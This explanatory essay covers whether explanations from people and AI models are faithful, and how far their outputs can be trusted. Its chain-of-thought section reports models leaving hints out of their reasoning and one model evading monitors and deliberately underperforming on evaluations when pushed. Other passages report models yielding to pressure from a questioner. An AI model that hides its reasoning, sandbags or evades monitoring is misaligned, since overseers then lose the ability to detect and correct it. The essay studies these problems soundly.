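An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it reports what produced the output. Some users don't need a faithful explanation. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion can check its reasons against the patient's notes, whether or not those reasons produced the opinion. But an engineer who wants to know whether the model will make the same mistake again needs to know what caused it.

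### How well people know their own causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, found that people often misjudge what influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

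In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, in this example) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right. If 10% would have said Tide anyway, the word pairs made the difference for only about half of those who said it, and nobody can tell which students those were.

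Nisbett also ran an experiment with Nancy Bellows that suggests where such reports come from. Women read a file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the file described her as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

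| Quality rated | Correlation of the women's reports with the true effects | Correlation of the women's reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were right only about intelligence, and their reports resembled the outsiders' guesses whether they were right or wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common theories about what influences people. Most people know that good grades make someone seem intelligent, so a report based on that theory will usually be correct. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a strict test of self-knowledge, in which a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows only the general situation.

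Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other influences may have mattered more than the one they were studying. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings study tests whether people know the causes of a mental process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it does not help someone who wants to know what caused a person to choose those stockings.

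In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said later that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%.

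Some people explained their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswapped ones. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation.

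Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Later measurements of people's pupils, however, suggest that some may register a swap without reporting it. The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

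Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with 50 people choosing the better of two AI replies, a judgement that developers use to train language models. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 times that their chosen reply was swapped for the other one. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was given the other reply instead, and praised it as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

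### What a chain of thought leaves out

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, but this text can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with something in the prompt that favoured one option. In one version, the answer to every worked example was A. The models often switched to the favoured option, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and justified it on other grounds. Of 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed, only one mentioned the feature that had influenced the model.

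Those models had no special training in reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

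A fair score has to exclude switches that would have happened without the hint. Suppose that, on questions with four options, a model given a hint switches to the hinted answer 200 times and to the two other new answers 40 times in total. Chance alone would produce about 20 switches to any one option, so the hint probably caused about 180 of the 200. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 cases, the score is 50 out of 180, or 28%, instead of 25%. Chen's team made a similar correction.

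Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude's chains of thought more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

These results apply most clearly to influences that a model can use without writing anything down, such as a hint. A long calculation may be impossible for the model unless it writes out the steps, and Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the chain of thought is more informative in such cases. They found that models could hide what they were doing from someone reading the chain of thought only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

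Developers who read chains of thought for safety need to be able to detect bad behaviour from the text, even if it doesn't mention every influence. The extent to which the text allows this is called monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reported that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

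OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that require little reasoning, which fits Emmons and colleagues' argument. OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, having received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. But if the system that raises those flags relies partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop may be due to misbehaviour that it can no longer detect.

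Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was less reassuring. The Stack quotes him as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now" and that he is deeply worried by the downward trend.

### How a model adds and how it says it adds

Researchers can test some of a model's explanations for its answers by tracing the calculation inside the network. In Anthropic's addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate of 36 + 59 with a separately calculated last digit, but said that it had carried the 1. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the model can find the answer without carrying.

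The model's schoolbook explanation is a good reason to believe the answer, since anyone can follow the steps and get 95, but it doesn't describe how the model produced that answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to calculate and to explain separately. Training on sums favours any internal calculation that produces the right digits, while training on people's explanations teaches it how people explain addition. A teacher who believed the model's explanation might try to correct a wrong answer by looking for the column with the mistake, but the network didn't work in columns.

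The same researchers found a chain of thought that worked backwards from an answer the model had been given. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round the result down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine. Inside the network, it used the user's answer to find a value that would fit, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. It then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by five gave 4. The working looked like an independent check of the user's answer, but it was derived from that answer.

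### Whether models can report their own states

A model might still have some access to its own activity. To find out, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in Claude models (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2025). He used steering, which here meant adding the activity for a word such as "bread" during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He could check the answer because he knew which concept he had planted.

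With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. A positive report is therefore much more informative than a negative one. If Lindsey planted a concept in 100 of 200 trials, the model would correctly report about 20 concepts and raise no false alarms. It would report nothing in the other 180 trials, but 80 of those would contain a planted concept. Gurnee and colleagues later found a 54% success rate in their own version of the test, which suggests that this ability is not fixed at 20%, though the two set-ups differ.

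Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the corresponding concept into the model's internal activity before that point, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The reason was a confabulation, but the model's judgement about whether it had intended the word depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text.

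Researchers can also apply Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge to models, using a second model as the outsider. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained other models on the same records of that behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, but only on simple tasks. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely words, and a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

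Sometimes a model is asked to explain a choice it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which the experimenters told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. A person would pick one and remember it. The model made no such choice, and its answers when asked later were spread across the ten options. Once the experimenters wrote a particular choice into its context and labelled it secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. It could keep a secret that was in its context, but the instruction to choose had not put one there.

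### Explanation through questioning

People confabulate reasons for what they do, yet they explain themselves to one another well enough to live and work together. In an essay for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue that this works because people test one another's reasons by asking further questions instead of taking them at face value. They propose treating AI systems in the same way. On this view, two parties reach an explanation through interaction, and they need not examine the system's internal workings. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, similarly criticise researchers for studying AI explanations as fixed objects although users now experience them as conversation.

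The property manager could apply Chater and Myers's suggestions to a lease. She could ask the model which clause supports the notice date, and what the date would be if the lease had started a month later. She could compare its answers on two leases with the same terms, and check whether the model stays coherent over a long conversation. If an answer contradicts one from yesterday, she could quote the earlier one and ask the model to reconcile them. These checks would test whether the model's reasons support its answers, and most need no technical skill.

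Such questioning is less useful for finding causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe carrying the 1 for every sum in a long list, correctly work out what would change if a digit were different, and defend the method against objections, yet still be wrong about how it adds. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers might also have kept insisting they liked the knit of the stockings.

Changing the input and running the model again is a stronger test than asking it what it would do. This is easier with a model than with a person, who remembers the first answer and may try to be consistent. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidates after reading a short profile of each. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a film called *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi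 added a false sentence about the director's death, the model switched to that film and cited the sentence. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

The results were mixed. For three models choosing between four candidates, supplying the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not significant for another three models, or for the first three when they chose between six candidates. In the six-candidate test, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. Editing a rival's profile can therefore sway a model even when the added sentence is irrelevant. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing information.

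Models under cross-examination may also give way to the questioner. Wu asked fifteen models to choose the better of two replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Some models relied on their own written reasons to notice the error. When the first answer contained only the choice and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu described the choice correctly but explicitly pressed the models to change it, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

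Conversely, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer when it can see that the answer was its own. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to another model. So a model that holds firm or backs down under questioning may be responding to who gave the answer, or to the questioner's tone, rather than to the evidence. The manager can reduce this problem by asking the question again in a new conversation, in neutral words and without showing the first answer.

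Chater and Myers warn that a sufficiently capable system, human or AI, could pass all their checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter, and that a coherent system may be trying to deceive the person questioning it. They therefore keep a place for internal analysis in safety work, debugging and science, and want questioning to continue after release, for as long as the system is in use. OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra make the warning more urgent, since a model that can control its chain of thought could probably also keep its answers consistent.

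### What human kinship adds

Chater and Myers acknowledge that people in conversation rely on what they have in common as well as on the questions they ask. They share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body, so each can expect the other to have roughly familiar goals and beliefs. If a colleague says she left a meeting early because she felt ill, her listener knows what feeling ill is like and what it tends to make people do.

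The experiment with the job applicant shows why this matters even when people have little insight into themselves. The women who judged the applicant's intelligence were right about their own reasons because they applied a theory about people that was true of them. A language model has picked up the same theories from human writing, but nothing guarantees that they are true of the model. A child who learned at school to carry digits is probably right when she says that she carried the 1. Claude gave the same explanation, but it was false in Claude's case. Kinship makes people's shared guesses about the causes of one another's behavior much more likely to be right, even though it gives them no access to those causes.

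People are also answerable for their explanations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking consists partly of reasoning with and against others who can challenge it. When AI systems debate, by contrast, they mostly change their answers by agreeing with each other and tend to end up with something like a majority vote. If a colleague says she turned down an invoice because it lacked a signature, and then approves an unsigned one next week, her co-workers will ask about it. Expecting that question gives her a reason to make her explanation true. A model that handles another unsigned invoice a week later may not have its earlier explanation in context.

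Experiments can partly substitute for kinship. The manager can save the model's reasons and test them against later leases, changing one clause at a time. Researchers with access to the network can also use ablation or planted activity to check whether the information a model cites affects its answer. These experiments have to establish, for each kind of task, what people can usually assume about one another. A good result for lease dates is little evidence that the same model's account of its arithmetic is true.

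## Justifying the use of an AI system's output

The property manager may never learn how her model arrives at a notice date, but she still has to decide whether to send a tenant a letter based on it. Since she can't follow the calculation, she needs some other justification for acting on the result. Some philosophers think a good track record is enough. Others think certain decisions, such as refusing someone a loan, also require reasons from a person who can answer questions about them.

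### Opacity and reliability

This problem is usually called epistemic opacity, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if a being like her could never know everything relevant. A route calculation may be opaque to a driver but not to the engineer who programmed it. Large networks are opaque even to their builders, who can print out every weight without knowing which ones matter to a particular answer.

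Much of what people know comes from opaque processes too. A woman who spots her brother in a crowd does not know how her visual cortex recognised him, yet she is justified in believing he is there. According to Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They described four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow each step of the calculation. Developers can check that the program does what they intended and that its results match the world. They can also test whether small changes in its assumptions alter the results. Users can look at its record of successes and failures, and experts can judge whether the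 methods and results make sense.

Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it works. They rely on trials, and many past treatments had convincing explanations but did not work. London therefore argued that accuracy should count for more than explainability, but that regulators should limit each AI system to tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy.

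### What 300 successes can show

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 300 scans and it makes no mistakes. Its true failure rate is probably not zero, since a rare fault might not have shown up yet. If the system fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

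(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, p is about 1%. A system with a failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 about 4.9% of the time, and a worse system would do so less often. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. By the same "rule of three", supporting a failure rate below one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting one below one in a million takes 3 million. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

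The trials must be independent. If the 300 scans are ten each from 30 patients, and the system tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 30 trials. The limit is then about 10%.

New cases must also resemble the tested ones. If a tenth of next year's scans come from a type of machine that was absent from the test, the 300 successes put no upper limit on the failure rate for those scans, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about 11%.

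### When the hospital or the user changes

John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network's performance can drop considerably at a new hospital. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new images from those systems, but 0.82 on images from another hospital system. About a third of the images from one of the original systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could do well partly by recognising where an image came from. Networks could tell images from the two systems apart almost perfectly, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

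A change of user can have a similar effect. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave language models written descriptions of medical problems, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models to work through the same problems named one in fewer than 34.5%. They often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several. The high score measured how the models performed when given a complete description, so it is much weaker evidence of how well they would help a patient typing at home.

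Using a system's output can change the conditions that made it accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, recalls a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could be treated at home. One program learned from hospital records that asthma lowered the risk. It did so because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but sending asthma patients home would have removed the treatment that produced it. The researchers could see this mistake because the program produced readable rules. They rejected a more accurate neural network, partly because other mistakes in it might have gone unnoticed. London's remedy, a trial of the system in its intended use, could also reveal the error, though perhaps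 only after patients had come to harm.

Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the generality problem. The same X-ray reading is an instance of "reading chest X-rays", "reading X-rays from portable machines" and "reading portable X-rays of children". A system might be right 99% of the time on chest X-rays overall but 70% of the time on portable X-rays of children. Reliabilism does not specify which rate to use when judging whether a doctor's belief about a particular child is justified. The rate for the narrowest group with enough test cases is usually the sensible choice, but someone has to know which differences between cases affect accuracy.

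### Why the same inference is safer for people

A hospital that hires an experienced radiologist relies on her record elsewhere, as it would with an AI system, but it has better grounds for doing so because radiologists have similar eyes and brains and learned in similar ways. Thousands of radiologists have changed hospitals before, and how they performed afterward is evidence of how she will perform. The hospital can expect new equipment to slow her down for a week and a night without sleep to make her careless. It doesn't need to worry that an invisible change to a scan will make her mistake a healthy lung for a diseased one, as it might with a neural network.

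Shared biology also supports London's examples. If aspirin worked in one group of patients, it will probably work in the next because human bodies are much alike, though not identical. Codeine, for example, gives little relief to the 5–10% of people of European descent whose livers barely convert it into morphine.

People can also fail together in surprising ways. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last set. Twenty did not report seeing it. The experiment is a useful warning about radiologists in general because they all share the limits of attention that caused the failure. But a flaw in one neural network may be absent from the next, so each new AI system needs its own tests.

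### Decisions that need reasons

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a system's result, but does not by itself justify her in acting on it. She also has to consider, for example, what the patient values and who will be responsible for the outcome.

The difference between justifying a belief and justifying an action is greater when an institution denies someone something, such as a loan. Suppose a bank's system predicts that an applicant will not repay, and such predictions are usually right. The bank may be justified in believing that she is a poor risk, but the system's overall accuracy doesn't show that the bank used the correct records or treated her fairly. The debt that lowered her score might belong to someone with the same name. She can also ask whether it is fair to count her postcode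 against her, even if postcodes help to predict repayment.

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations from powerful institutions to look after their own interests. An applicant who knows that her short time in her current job counted against her can wait six months and apply again, and one who knows that a debt was listed by mistake can have it removed.

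Explanations can also make a less accurate system better overall by helping people correct its mistakes. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people who would repay a loan, an opaque system wrongly refuses 40 and a more understandable one wrongly refuses 60. If explanations help 30 of the 60 show that the bank made a mistake, 30 wrong refusals remain, compared with 40 for the opaque system if nobody can successfully challenge it. The advantage disappears if 20 or fewer people win their appeals, so a bank would need to measure how well its appeals work.

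A human reviewer does not solve the problem if she knows no more than the applicant. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model that treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the model had selected them. So although an official could be named as responsible, she could not explain the selection to a parent.

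People often misjudge the causes of their own choices, so the reasons a loan officer gives for refusing a loan may not be what moved her. They can still justify the refusal, because it has to be judged on those reasons and not on what went on in her head. If she writes that the applicant's income was too low, a manager or a court can check whether it was and whether the bank applied the same limit to others. She could also use an AI system to prepare the decision, provided she can find reasons that support it and is prepared to answer for them.

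### Whether AI faces a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often ask more of AI than of people. A judge is expected to explain her decisions in terms of facts, rules and aims, not the activity of her neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should generally be enough for an AI system. Some human decisions, such as the verdicts of English juries, come with no reasons. People are also inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases separately. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55%.

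One reply is that people understand human errors better than AI errors. Airlines limit pilots' hours because tired people make mistakes, and courts exclude some kinds of evidence because jurors tend to give them too much weight. These safeguards came from long experience with human judgement, and similar ones for AI are still new.

Another reply is that when many institutions share a system, it can repeat the same error wherever a person goes. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If their loan officers make unrelated mistakes, only one good applicant in 1,000 is refused by all three. If the lenders all buy the same score, they all refuse the same 100 in 1,000.

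This reply is weaker where people share a prejudice. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to American employers. Applicants with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names and similar CVs. Applying to other employers would not have helped the latter group much. A biased program is also easier to test than thousands of managers, and its developers can correct every copy at once.

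Anyone who demands a complete account of a network's workings but accepts a person's word is applying a double standard. It is fair, however, to demand more testing of an AI system than of a person, because employers already know a great deal about how people go wrong. These extra demands should shrink as evidence about a particular system builds up.

### What European law asks

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for recruitment, credit checks and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role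 and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the Act, which requires explanations, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, did not change this date but postponed many other rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. These include the requirement that developers show their systems are accurate and robust.

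Few people may be able to use the Article 86 right yet. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* points out that the delay also covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that none of its systems has that status before December 2027. The Act also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares (2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*) that a hiring system exempted this way might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. On a literal reading, the exemption also covers Article 86, but a court will probably have to settle this.

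Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a mobile phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU's highest court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used her data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that the court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

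| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | An explanation, and usually a human review and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond and a human review | 20 November 2026 |
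| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with the doubts above |

The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive come closer than Article 86 to what the reasons account requires, because they connect the explanation to a person who can reconsider the decision. The directive also applies when a loan officer makes the final choice with the help of a score. Under the GDPR, a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender gives it a decisive role.

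American credit law applies the same standard to decisions made by people and by machines. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

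## When people rely on AI too much or too little

A person can have good reasons to use an AI system and still use it badly. The property manager might send a tenant a wrong date because the model's answer sounded confident, or reject a correct one because the model made a mistake on the previous lease. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that people's trust should match what a system can do, since too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. Later experiments found that people usually do better with AI than without it, but that on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of them would alone. One likely reason is that people have trouble telling right outputs from wrong ones.

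### Measuring reliance with two rates

The share of AI outputs that someone accepts is a poor measure of calibrated reliance, because she may be accepting the incorrect ones. It is better to measure separately how often she accepts correct outputs and how often she accepts incorrect ones. Someone who relies too little accepts few of the correct outputs, someone who relies too much accepts many of the incorrect ones, and the same person can do both.

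Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Its user accepts 90% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. She decides the other cases herself and gets 70% of those right.

| Model's output | Cases | User accepts | User decides alone | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 72 | 8 | 72 + 5.6 = 77.6 |
| Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 + 5.6 = 5.6 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 16 | 83.2 |

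Together, the user and the model are right 83.2% of the time, compared with 80% for the model alone and 70% for the user alone. For every 100 outputs, she corrects 5.6 of the model's mistakes and replaces 2.4 of its right answers with wrong ones. If she accepted only 30% of the wrong outputs, she would correct 9.8 mistakes, and joint accuracy would rise to 87.4%. But if she accepted 84% of outputs at random, the same overall share as in the table, joint accuracy would be 78.4%, below the 80% she would get by accepting everything.

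The same habits make the results worse when the model is better. With a model that is right in 95 of 100 cases, this user would correct 1.4 mistakes and change about 2.9 right answers to wrong ones, so the pair would be right about 93.6% of the time. As models improve, a user has to get better at spotting their errors just to avoid making the results worse.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars. An AI system gave them advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw what the system had concluded from each source. Some people in each group also received written explanations. The extra information made people follow more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Between two of the four groups, the share of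 correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

The advice was right 75% of the time, so these rates imply that the first group was right in at most 61.8% of cases and the second in at most 66.9%. The second group gained because most of the advice it followed was good, although it was barely better at telling good advice from bad. Both groups would have done better by following all the advice.

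### When the pair beats the better partner

Many experiments report that AI helps, on the evidence that people do better with it than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why this can be a weak test. If the AI is more accurate than the person, she can improve just by following all its recommendations. It is then unclear why she should be involved, except for legal or ethical reasons. A harder test is whether the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

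Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied both tests to 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

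People and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
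| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy alone cannot explain why it helped more with birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to overrule an AI that is better at it.

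The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), but seemed to gain when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In creative work, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

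Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, gathering 1,955 results from 420 papers in the run of 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

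The shortfall looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. They also excluded papers that had not yet passed peer review, which probably leaves out many tests of the newest models. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments. On this evidence, more capable AI has not made people better at combining its judgement with their own.

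### Mistakes that people can see

Researchers have described two opposite attitudes to machine advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than a person. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

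An experiment with a chatbot suggests how both can be true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked 420 students questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then gave them advice on five of the questions. About half discussed these five with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. For each student, the model argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students who talked with the model gave up their correct answer.

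| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

When students learned the correct answers, they relied far less on a model that had misled them. When they did not, the model's record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% may be due to chance. In the researchers' earlier experiments, students relied heavily on the model from the first conversation and became more sceptical only when they saw it make mistakes. People may start with something like appreciation of a model and move towards aversion once they see it make errors.

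Feedback did not make students good at judging individual answers. After the model gave four correct answers, two thirds of the students abandoned their own correct answer to a fifth question when the model gave a wrong one. They had learned how reliable the model was overall, but this didn't help them recognize when it was wrong. A good record is a reason to rely on a system, but it also makes people more likely to miss a rare error.

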